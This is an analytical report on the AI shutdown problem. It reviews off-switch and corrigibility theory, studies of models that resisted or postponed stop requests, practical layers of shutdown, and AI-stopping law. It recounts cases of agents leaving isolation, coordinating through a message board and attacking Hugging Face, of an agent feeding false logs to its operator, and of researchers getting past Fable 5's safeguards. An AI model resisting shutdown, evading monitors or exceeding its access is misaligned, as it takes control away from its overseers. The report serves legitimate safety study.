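The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed up the main argument for expecting a machine to resist being switched off as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine built to fetch coffee fails if somebody switches it off on the way, so staying on is a step towards fetching the coffee, even if the machine has no fear of death or survival instinct. The same is true of curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps.

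The argument applies only to an agent that can take the possibility of shutdown into account, can do something about it, and acts consistently enough to be described as pursuing a goal. The agent must also have a goal that shutdown would set back, and no other goal that matters more to it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, as an example of a system the argument does not cover. MuZero has no information about its off switch and no means of blocking it, so whether it shuts down depends only on people.

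The retailer's agent meets some of these conditions. It was trained on text that mentions off switches, and it can run commands. Its training rewarded it for finishing tasks, but that does not show that it pursues any goal consistently.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine would do better by leaving its off switch alone. Their machine can take an action at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the machine off. The machine's goal is to benefit the human, but it is unsure whether the action would do so.

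Suppose the retailer's agent wants to reorganise the sales table. It estimates a 60% chance that the change is worth +10 to the retailer and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. The expected values are:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to an employee who knows the true value: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the employee allows the change if it would help and stops it if it would do damage. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a machine of this kind never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

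The advantage shrinks or disappears if the machine is certain or the human makes mistakes. In this table, the error rate is the chance that the employee stops a good change or allows a bad one:

| Agent's belief about the change | Employee's error rate | Act | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% of −20 | 0% | −2 | 0 | **6** |
| 60% chance of +10, 40% of −20 | 20% | −2 | 0 | **3.2** |
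| 60% chance of +10, 40% of −20 | 50% | −2 | **0** | −1 |
| 95% chance of +10, 5% of −20 | 20% | **8.5** | 0 | 7.4 |
| Certain of +10 | 0% | **10** | 0 | **10** |
| Certain of +10 | 20% | **10** | 0 | 8 |

An agent that is certain gains nothing from a perfect employee and does better by bypassing a fallible one. An agent that is only fairly confident may also do better by bypassing the employee, as the fourth row shows.

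A machine should sometimes ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the child a button that stops the car. But a machine that can ignore its off switch could also wrongly overrule an engineer if it underestimates the engineer's judgement.

Developers could try to make a machine less certain, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. In the paper's simulations, a machine that was more uncertain than the evidence justified produced less value, and the loss grew when it had more actions to choose from. A coding agent has a vast number of possible actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off, in which a machine that is too uncertain defers so often that it is of little use.

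Uncertainty also helps only if the machine is uncertain about the right thing. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a machine whose programmers told it to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and investigate, but still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their game, in which the machine can learn about the human's preferences only from the human's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself.

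The game describes a machine that designers might aim to build. Nobody programs a language model with an explicit, well-calibrated estimate of what would benefit its user, so developers cannot use the result to predict how the retailer's agent would respond to being stopped.

### Agents that learn from interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error might learn to avoid interruptions because they reduce its reward. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. In a simplified version, sorting earns 0.6 and carrying earns 1. But it rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, someone has to switch it off and bring it in, so it earns nothing. Carrying therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owner would rather it carried boxes.

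Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not stop it from eventually learning how best to act assuming no further interruptions. This property depends on the agent's learning rule. Q-learning, a standard method, updates its estimate of an action's value using the reward and the value of the best action available next, even if an interruption forces the agent to do something else. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so interruptions distort its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

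The agent has to keep exploring, so early in training pressing the button must sometimes have no effect, which would make a safety team uncomfortable. The chance that the button works then rises towards 100%. The proof for Q-learning also assumes a finite environment in which the agent can get from any situation to any other. A company's computer systems don't meet that assumption, because a deleted backup may be gone for good.

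The result removes one cause of resistance, learning from one's own interruptions. A language model could still resist for other reasons. Its training text includes descriptions of shutdowns, and it may never have been shut down itself.

### Corrigibility and the value of obeying

Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to tolerate being stopped, avoid deceiving its programmers, and repair a broken shutdown button or at least report it. Nayebi later proved that no general procedure can reliably identify such an agent.

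Soares and colleagues proved that the obvious way to make an agent accept shutdown can fail in two ways. This approach rewards the agent for its normal work if nobody presses the button, and for shutting down if somebody does. In one type of failure, the agent interferes with the button because doing so raises its expected reward. Suppose finishing the job is worth 100, obeying a shutdown is worth 20, and there is a 50% chance that someone presses the button. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. If it gives up 5 points of work to reduce the chance of a press to 10%, it expects 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 20 = 87.5.

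If obeying is worth 200 points instead, the agent gets 150 on average by leaving the button alone. It gets 189.5 on average by giving up the same 5 points to raise the chance of a press to 90%, so it tries to get itself shut down. This could be dangerous because an agent that cannot reach its own button might do something harmful to make people press it.

If obeying a shutdown command and finishing its task are both worth 100 to an agent, it gains nothing by preventing the shutdown button from being pressed or by causing it to be pressed. But it also has no reason to keep the button working, so it might not repair a broken one. Soares and colleagues set five requirements for a solution and found no design that met all of them.

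They also rejected simply adding penalties for deception and for blocking the shutdown button. An agent with a reason to deceive its programmers would still have a reason to look for a method that the penalty's definition of deception missed. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley extended the argument to a wider class of agents. In his theorems, an agent "prefers" an outcome if it acts as though it does, whatever is happening inside it.

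His first theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. If six conditions hold, the agent will try to prevent a press when it prefers what happens if the button stays unpressed, and try to cause one when it prefers what happens after a press. Most of the conditions are modest, such as thinking one step ahead and favouring better odds of a preferred outcome. Another is that the agent has no aversion to the act of interfering with the button.

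The second theorem suggests that a useful agent will often have such a preference. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover between zero and five in either a short run or a long one. That makes 36 pairs of one short run and one long run. If the agent regards a short run with three facts as exactly as good as a long run with two, it must prefer a long run with three facts to that short run. It can therefore lack a preference in at most six of the 36 pairs, and it must prefer one run to the other in the remaining 30 or more.

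According to the third theorem, patient agents will make sacrifices to influence the shutdown button. An agent that would rather discover 101 facts later than 50 now would also give up those 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. Developers want agents to be patient, because long projects require early work that is useful only later.

A developer could train the agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts that this would provide much assurance, because the agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference that came up in training, or its aversion might be too weak to outweigh a much larger reward. Developers cannot currently inspect a model well enough to rule out a narrow or weak aversion. As with the full disk, the same training record can fit either a general aversion or a narrow one.

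The retailer's agent probably does not meet all of Thornley's conditions, because its choices vary between runs and with small changes in wording. But an agent that breaks the conditions by accident may still resist being stopped.

Thornley's preferred solution is to break one of the conditions deliberately. People sometimes have no preference between two very different options, such as a career in law and one in music, and an extra $100 a year in one career would not make them prefer it. He has worked on training agents to have this kind of lack of preference between runs of different lengths, while still preferring better results among runs of the same length. Such an agent would have no reason to give anything up for a longer run.

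### An AI whose main goal is to be shut down

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers making shutdown an AI's main goal and useful work its second goal. Such an AI would do the work if it could not reach its off switch, but would press the switch if it were capable enough to reach it.

Conitzer's design puts an AI whose main goal is to be switched off inside two nested sandboxes, or closed software environments. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weaker and has the off switch just outside it. Any ability that would worry the developers should also give the AI an easy way out of the inner sandbox. For example, the developers could set up a website that switches the AI off as soon as it visits. An AI that had gained unrestricted internet access could achieve its main goal by visiting that site, and would have no reason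 to do anything else online.

Goldstein and Robinson had proposed a similar tripwire in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024). Soares and colleagues had objected that such an AI might manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious. It matters less if the AI can reach the switch itself, but an AI that can't might still try to frighten its operators into pressing the switch.

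Conitzer gives an informal proof that the method would prevent anyone from ever creating a dangerous AI, as long as four assumptions hold:

1. Every dangerous set of abilities includes a lesser set that is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test an AI with such lesser abilities before they build a dangerous one.
3. That AI does escape and press the button immediately.
4. The developers then stop building stronger AI.

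He calls these assumptions "rather strong". The third depends on training the AI to have exactly the intended goal. He notes that a model trained to complete every objective might put off shutting down until it had finished its second objective. The fourth depends on people, who might switch the system back on with a stronger inner sandbox. The design could also fail if the AI worked well for years and reached its switch only after people had come to depend on it.

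### The sceptical reply

*The Law of Stop* reports real progress on resistance to stopping but no robust solution. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions whether anyone has shown the problem to be as hard as this work assumes. He focuses on the claim that matters most for existential risk: it is difficult to build a competent agent that will shut down when asked, if its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. He argues that each of the main arguments for this claim needs substantial extra assumptions.

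The argument that an agent will resist shutdown to achieve its goals depends on assumptions about everything the agent values. Staying on might help an agent fetch coffee, but the agent may also value people's welfare or respect their wishes, and these can count against staying on. A catastrophe would also ruin many goals. To conclude that the agent would resist shutdown even if doing so caused a catastrophe, one has to assume that it cares little about human welfare or that its other goals outweigh that concern.

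Thorstad thinks Thornley's first theorem leaves out what changes when somebody makes a request. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to stop could similarly change an agent's choice in two ways. It is evidence that carrying on may be harmful, as in the off-switch game. It also means that carrying on would mean disobeying someone, which an agent that respects people's wishes would count as a reason to stop.

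A third argument is based on how many possible goals would lead a model to avoid shutdown. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar considered an agent in a situation unlike any in its training. For each set of rewards that would make the agent accept shutdown there, they could construct others that fit the training equally well but would make it avoid shutdown. They did this by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for some other lasting outcome. If training is equally likely to produce any of these sets of rewards, the agent is much more likely to avoid shutdown than accept it. Thorstad rejects this assumption because models apply what they learn in training to new cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if no albino snake appeared in its training. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026)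 makes a similar objection to earlier work by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It argues that knowing what would happen under most rearrangements of an agent's values tells us little about how that agent will behave.

Thorstad is right that the theorems do not establish a high risk of catastrophe, but his replies also rest on assumptions. A request counts as evidence only if the agent trusts the judgement of the person making it, and the off-switch game shows what can happen if it does not. Models also learn lessons that nobody intended, as the fish recipes showed. The retailer also needs its agent to stop in more ordinary cases, even when the agent sees no harm in continuing, and Thorstad's argument about catastrophe does not cover these.

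Thorstad also argues that proposed remedies can make agents less useful. His main example is a 2026 study by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, who trained agents to have no preference between games of different lengths. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins and could delay the end of the game by stepping on a button. The training rewarded them for making each possible length equally likely and for collecting as many coins as they could in whatever length resulted. They learned to do both almost perfectly.

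However, such an agent passes up coins it could collect by staying longer. Suppose it can collect one coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. If it chooses each length half the time, it collects 50.5 coins on average instead of 100. The loss has no upper limit, because the long game can always be extended. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues recognise this problem.

How much the loss matters depends on who should decide how long a run lasts. If the retailer sets a limit of 200 tool calls, it does not want the agent to extend that limit, so it loses nothing it wanted when the agent passes up a chance to do so. But if the agent has to judge whether a repair needs another hour, flipping a coin would be a poor way to decide. Thorstad advises finding out how common resistance is, and what causes it, before accepting such losses.

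### A wish to survive or confused instructions

Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests. The best-known study, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, covered 13 models. Thorstad reports that the three most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time while they had a task to finish.

Those models had instructions to complete a task and no clear instruction to put the shutdown first. When the researchers added an instruction to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% with a clearer version of the instruction, and to 2% when shutdown was given priority over every other instruction. Schlatter and colleagues concluded that resistance can be hard to eliminate in some models and situations.

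Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about what to do. When they told three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the shutdown was meant to wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one. A model trying to survive should have resisted more after learning this, so the result is good evidence against a wish to survive in those tests, though it does not rule one out in other models or situations.

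Thorstad adds that this was one study of one task in which nobody would have been seriously harmed, and that most of the remaining trouble came from a single model. He concludes that shutdown requests should be clear and give reasons. For an operator, though, a confused agent that keeps going can do as much damage as one trying to survive. The difference matters mainly for the remedy, because clearer instructions can fix confusion but might not change a model with a persistent goal of its own.

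### Stop requests in the middle of real work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (October 2026) tested stop requests across a much wider range of work. They took records of coding agents' jobs, cut each off at various points, inserted one of six stop requests and recorded how a model responded. They tested seven models, each on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, for a total of 63,000 tests.

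An agent has good reason to doubt an unexpected message telling it to stop, because an attacker might have planted it. The team therefore gave the models a tool to check whether a request carried the operator's digital signature. They also ran a smaller set of tests without the tool, and another in which they hid fake requests in files and data that the models read. These are the results for difficult command-line tasks:

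| Model | Did not comply, no signature check | Did not comply, check available | Stopped for a fake request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 11.7% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 3.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 23.0% | 0.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 0.4% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 8.5% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 1.1% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.7% | 0.3% | 12 of 32 |

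When models couldn't check who had sent a stop request, those that were best at obeying real requests also tended to be the easiest to stop with fake ones. The 23% for Claude Fable 5 therefore looks more like caution than defiance, especially since it fell to zero once the model could check. The sample of fake requests is small, but the gap between 26 and 0 is too large to be chance.

Verifying a stop request did not guarantee compliance. In recorded sessions from real developers, 60.8% of the failures to comply came after the tool had confirmed the signature. Kimi, for instance, verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its repair was finished but not yet submitted. When a request warned that the agent had used 95% of its token budget and must stop, Kimi treated this as a reason to hurry. Compliance also depended heavily on the wording of the request. In the developer sessions,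 Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop, while all seven models together failed to comply with only 0.3% of messages that cancelled the task.

The reasons models gave mostly concerned unfinished work or doubts about the request, which fits the confused-instructions explanation better than a wish to survive. But the team warns that a stated reason may not be the real cause. The tests also gave models no chance to prevent a request from being sent. A model that talked its operator out of stopping it would have counted as fully compliant. The tests covered only goals given to the models in their instructions, not any they might have acquired in training.

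The models may have behaved better because they recognised they were being tested, though this explanation is less likely for the developer sessions. Outside judge models rated those sessions about as test-like as real use, with average scores of 0.79 and 0.81.

If the retailer sent a signed stop request to 1,000 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol on similar command-line work, about three would not comply, compared with about 117 of 1,000 agents running Qwen. With the signature check available, only 29% of the failures on the command-line tasks were explicit refusals or postponements. In most of the rest, the agent issued further commands. Because many agents would not announce a refusal, the retailer should check that each run has ended and cut off any agent still working.

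## Reaching every running copy, and who may order it

If an agent ignores a stop request, an operator has to cut it off by acting on something other than the model, such as the program that runs its loop, the passwords it uses or the computers it runs on. Different people control these, and stopping one can leave the others working. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) says there is "no single plug to pull" because powerful systems run across many computers.

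### Six layers of shutdown

| Layer | Who can stop it | What may keep running | What else the stop breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | The employee or the retailer's engineers | Commands already sent, and all other runs | One unfinished job |
| Session | The retailer, or whoever hosts the workspace | Jobs and accounts set up elsewhere | Other work in the same session |
| Credentials | The retailer and the companies whose systems the agent logs in to | The model, and any access nobody has listed | Other programs that share the password |
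| Service | The developer and the cloud companies that resell the model | Copies on machines the developer does not control | Every customer's agents |
| Hardware | The data centre's operator | Copies in other buildings | Everything else on those machines |
| Electrical power | The utility or grid operator | Servers with batteries or generators | Every other tenant of the building |

A session is the workspace around one or more runs. It holds the conversation, open files, logged-in connections and any helper agents that the first agent started. If the employee ends a run but leaves the session open, a helper may keep working, and the next run can continue the same conversation.

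Cancelling the agent's credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that let it into other systems) may not cut off its access at once. Some systems check only whether a token is genuine and unexpired, so a token that lasts 12 hours can keep working until it expires, even after somebody closes the account behind it.

The developer can withdraw a model from its service all at once or narrow access in steps, as OpenAI did with its research models after the July incident. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, arranges such measures on a ladder and lists how each could fail. Withdrawing the model fails if copies are already running on machines the developer does not control. Closing a data centre fails if its operator refuses, cannot be reached or has lost control of its own systems.

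Their ladder adds a step before cutting electrical power, which is to disconnect the building from the internet. The agent would keep computing but could not reach anyone else's systems. The authorities would have to deal with every company that carries traffic in or out, and the agent could use any connection they missed.

A wider stop does not always have the effect of a narrower one. Suppose two data centres each run a copy of the retailer's agent, and both copies use the same password for the sales database. If one operator switches off its servers, the copy in the other data centre can still log in. Cancelling the password would lock out both copies.

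### What a run leaves behind

Ending an agent's run does not reverse the changes it has already made to other systems. Suppose that on Monday the retailer's agent deals with the full disk by scheduling a nightly job that deletes the oldest sales records. It creates a separate database account for the job and saves a copy of the customer list in cloud storage. On Tuesday an engineer ends the run and cancels the agent's password. At 2:00 am on Wednesday the database server still starts the job, because the schedule is stored on the server and the job has its own account. The copy of the customer list is also still in cloud storage.

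The engineer has to find each of these separately, and the agent's log may not list them. If the agent wrote a script that created the account, the log might show only that the agent ran a script. Deleting everything the agent made is risky because staff may already rely on some of it, such as a new index that makes the sales report load faster.

The search becomes much harder when an agent has spread. In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, an agent breaks into a few hundred organisations and keeps creating new credentials, so nobody has a complete list of its access. If responders had an independent 99% chance of finding the agent's access at each of 300 organisations, they would have only about a 5% chance of finding all of it.

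The retailer can prepare for this by requiring approval for new accounts and scheduled jobs, and by setting them to expire after a week unless an employee renews them. If the nightly job were created without approval, it would then run at most seven times.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

Anyone can download published weights and run them without the developer's servers, so the developer cannot stop these copies by refusing requests. It can take down the download page and withdraw the licence, but it can enforce a licence only against people it can identify and take to court. People can also fine-tune or compress their copies, making the copies harder to recognise as the same model.

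If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% of them delete it when the developer asks, 100 copies remain, and their owners can share them again. Copying a 600-gigabyte file takes about 80 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

Closed weights can cause the same problem if somebody steals them or if the developer licenses them to run on a customer's machines. Such copies are hard to find because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, as Colgan and colleagues note. The sites that could run a model are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites that could train it. A safety team can still close the accounts a copy uses and protect the systems it might attack.

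### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government order in June 2026 showed how a developer withdraws a closed model at short notice. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities, and Amazon told officials on the night of Thursday 11 June.

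According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without details. The models were still available when the deadline passed.

The written order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It could therefore comply only by cutting off everyone, including people the order did not cover.

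IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's status notice, apparently timed at 8:50 pm in Washington. Axios reports that users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm. The stop therefore took between three and a half and just over four and a half hours from the written order, and up to nine hours from the telephone call. Anthropic's executives argued their case to officials that day, so a company that agreed with the order could probably have acted faster.

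Anthropic could not complete the withdrawal alone, because other companies also offered the models. It asked Amazon Web Services to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in its coding assistant, Copilot, the same day. Customers could switch to older Claude models, which stayed available.

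Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 by letter for a set of US organisations. Fortune (2026) reports that the letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, and the company said that outside cloud services would follow as quickly as possible. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

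The withdrawal is strong evidence that a company can take a closed model away from hundreds of millions of people in one evening. But the government was worried about what people might do with Fable 5, and nobody had to search for hidden copies or for accounts that the model had created. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence about stopping a model that acts against its operators.

### Cutting off the electricity

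When people misuse a model or it malfunctions, the government can order its owner to act, as it did with Anthropic. Colgan and colleagues ask what officials could do if an AI system had escaped its operator's control and no company would or could stop it. They concentrate on a system that runs on identifiable hardware and is only moderately dangerous, because officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency.

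In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model's closed weights, fine-tunes the model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a data centre that rents space to many companies. The licence gives the developer no control over the resulting agent or its hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into hundreds of organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and begins extracting payments that it calls consulting fees. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

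Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules for the grid do not provide for such an urgent disconnection. A court might eventually order one, but the agent could copy itself elsewhere while the case went on. The white paper identifies five ways a power cut could fail, including trouble locating the agent, backup power at the site, and unsettled questions about legal authority and institutions. It accepts that a power cut is unlikely to work against an agent that can move to new machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

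Backup power is a serious obstacle because data centres are built to survive the loss of the grid. The Rockefeller Institute's *Cloud, Cables, and Megawatts* (2026) describes the large battery systems and generators they keep. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The design company ZURB describes a power line failure outside Washington, after which data centres moved 3.1 gigawatts of demand from the grid to backup power in about 30 seconds.

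Officials sometimes want data centres to run without grid power. During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators so that residents could have more of the grid's power (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). The measure relieved the grid because the computers could run without it.

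If a site had enough generator fuel for 48 hours, an agent would still have time after a grid cut to copy a file that takes 80 minutes. *Power First* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on-site generation is moving from backup to permanent infrastructure, so grid cuts may become even less useful. Officials could ask the data centre's operator to switch off the generators too, but an operator willing to do that could switch off only the agent's servers and leave the other tenants running.

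### How often people stop harmful AI systems

*The Law of Stop*, by the Bar-Ilan University law professor Oren Perez, draws on about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Two language models from different laboratories coded each case independently, following rules Perez had fixed in advance. In about 80% of the 1,213 cases he kept for analysis, nobody had stopped the system.

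Perez looked at cases where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, and asked what was missing. In cases such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, it was mostly legal authority. People had a practical way to intervene but no clear right to use it. In cases involving vehicles, robots and autonomous agents, people mostly lacked the technical means.

The 80% figure does not measure how often attempts to stop AI systems fail. If an engineer halts an agent before it does damage, there may be no harm to report and so no entry in the database. Reports can also leave out how an incident ended. The coding is uncertain too. Two language models trained on similar text may misread a case in the same way, and deciding whether somebody could have stopped a system requires judging events that never happened.

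People may fail to stop a machine even when they have both the means and the authority. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026. His shirt tightened around his throat, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which any of them could have used. He died ten days later. An operator who is unsure whether an AI agent is doing anything wrong has more reason to hesitate than those riders did.

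### What the law requires

Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping AI systems. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system could start again.

Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. An agent that deleted each batch of records before copying it to an archive would have trouble meeting the safe-state requirement, however quickly its button worked. But the Act mainly applies the high-risk label to uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, so the requirement probably would not cover the retailer's reporting agent.

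Article 26(5) also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to suspend a system when they have reason to consider that it presents certain risks. Perez argues that the Act still leaves open who may order a suspension, on what evidence, and on what conditions the system may resume.

When Perez finished his survey in October 2026, no US federal or state law written for AI gave anyone the power to halt a system already in operation. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it. An executive order of June 2026 recognised the risks of AI agents but did not authorise mandatory approval of models before release. The government's order to Anthropic a few days later relied on export controls, but the government has not published the order or stated its legal basis.

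A member of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, but it had not become law by October. A piece from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu argues for a kill switch and calls the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic "warning shots". Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is unclear who would use such a switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

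Perez wants the law to assign these powers in advance. Operators would have a duty to maintain a way to stop an agent at every site where somebody could halt it. Public authorities would have an emergency power over the underlying infrastructure, and supervisors and independent evaluators a right to the evidence they need. Because any stop can fail, he also wants backup channels and plans for containing harm already under way.

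### The case against a government switch

A government that can switch off a company's main product could use that power in unrelated disputes. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that administration officials partly blamed the June withdrawal on Anthropic's failure to honour an executive order on cybersecurity. One person familiar with the matter said the export order created a "de-facto licensing regime" that would make companies afraid to cross the White House. Another source, giving the government's side, said the order would have been unnecessary if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and fixed the problem or paused access. Both sources were anonymous, and outsiders have no good way to tell whether the officials were punishing a company or dealing with one that would not act.

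Officials can also be wrong about the danger, so a stop this broad calls for strong evidence. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Amazon's report included one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight of the other models Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive Anthropic had shared the report with, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Anthropic has an interest in this account, but the government has disclosed no specific finding that contradicts it.

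One of the eight models was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer that had published the weights of earlier Kimi models. An American order cannot recall weights that people around the world have already downloaded. If the demonstration was dangerous, withdrawing Fable 5 removed only one of several ways to produce it.

A stop can also harm people who depend on the model. The organisations with access to Mythos 5 were using it to defend computer systems, and they lost it for at least two weeks. If hospitals and power companies came to rely on one model, officials might hesitate to withdraw it even when it was dangerous. An attacker who gained control of the switch could shut down all those services at once.

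These are good reasons to limit the government's power, but weaker reasons to have no law at all. Even without a specific law, the government withdrew Fable 5, and outsiders could not check its evidence or legal basis. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in statute. That statute could require officials to use the narrowest stop that would work, and make each order lapse after a few days unless a court renewed it.

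Even a well-written law would work best against companies that control their models. In the Brown scenario, the developer has no control over the agent, and the firm that runs it sees nothing wrong in its logs. Officials would have to find out which data centre hosts the agent and send the order there.

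## The July 2026 OpenAI incident: what was foreseen, noticed and stopped

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not forecast this, but its staff and monitoring tools had detected related problems three times in roughly the previous six weeks. Each time, agents either kept working or soon resumed.

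The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full abilities, so it ran them without the safeguards it uses for customers and relied on isolation instead. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Most of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never planned to release. The others ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

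### How 700 agents joined one attack

Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had turned an internal store of software packages into a message board. They posted over 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week, and about 700 of these agents later took part in the attack. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

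Nobody could have predicted which agent would leave the first message, but one of them was fairly likely to. Agents started two boards on 8 July, about five hours apart, and the agent that started the second did not know about the first. Agents in earlier training runs had started another in May.

Whether an agent joined the attack depended heavily on what other agents had posted. Early on 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part. After one of them showed that a way into Hugging Face worked, the share rose above 90% within hours.

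A developer who tested these agents one at a time would have badly underestimated the danger. If 10,000 isolated tests had produced no attack on an outside company, the rule of three would put the rate of such attacks at no more than about 0.03% of runs, or 9 in 30,000. But the rule applies only when runs are independent, and these agents influenced one another. One agent's discovery became part of the history that hundreds of others were working from, so hundreds misbehaved together.

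Individual agents still behaved differently. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that read the board, called the activity "clearly unethical" and stayed out. Another hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Predicting that action would have required predicting the other agent's message, much as predicting the retailer's deletion would have required predicting the full disk.

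### Warning signs that nobody combined

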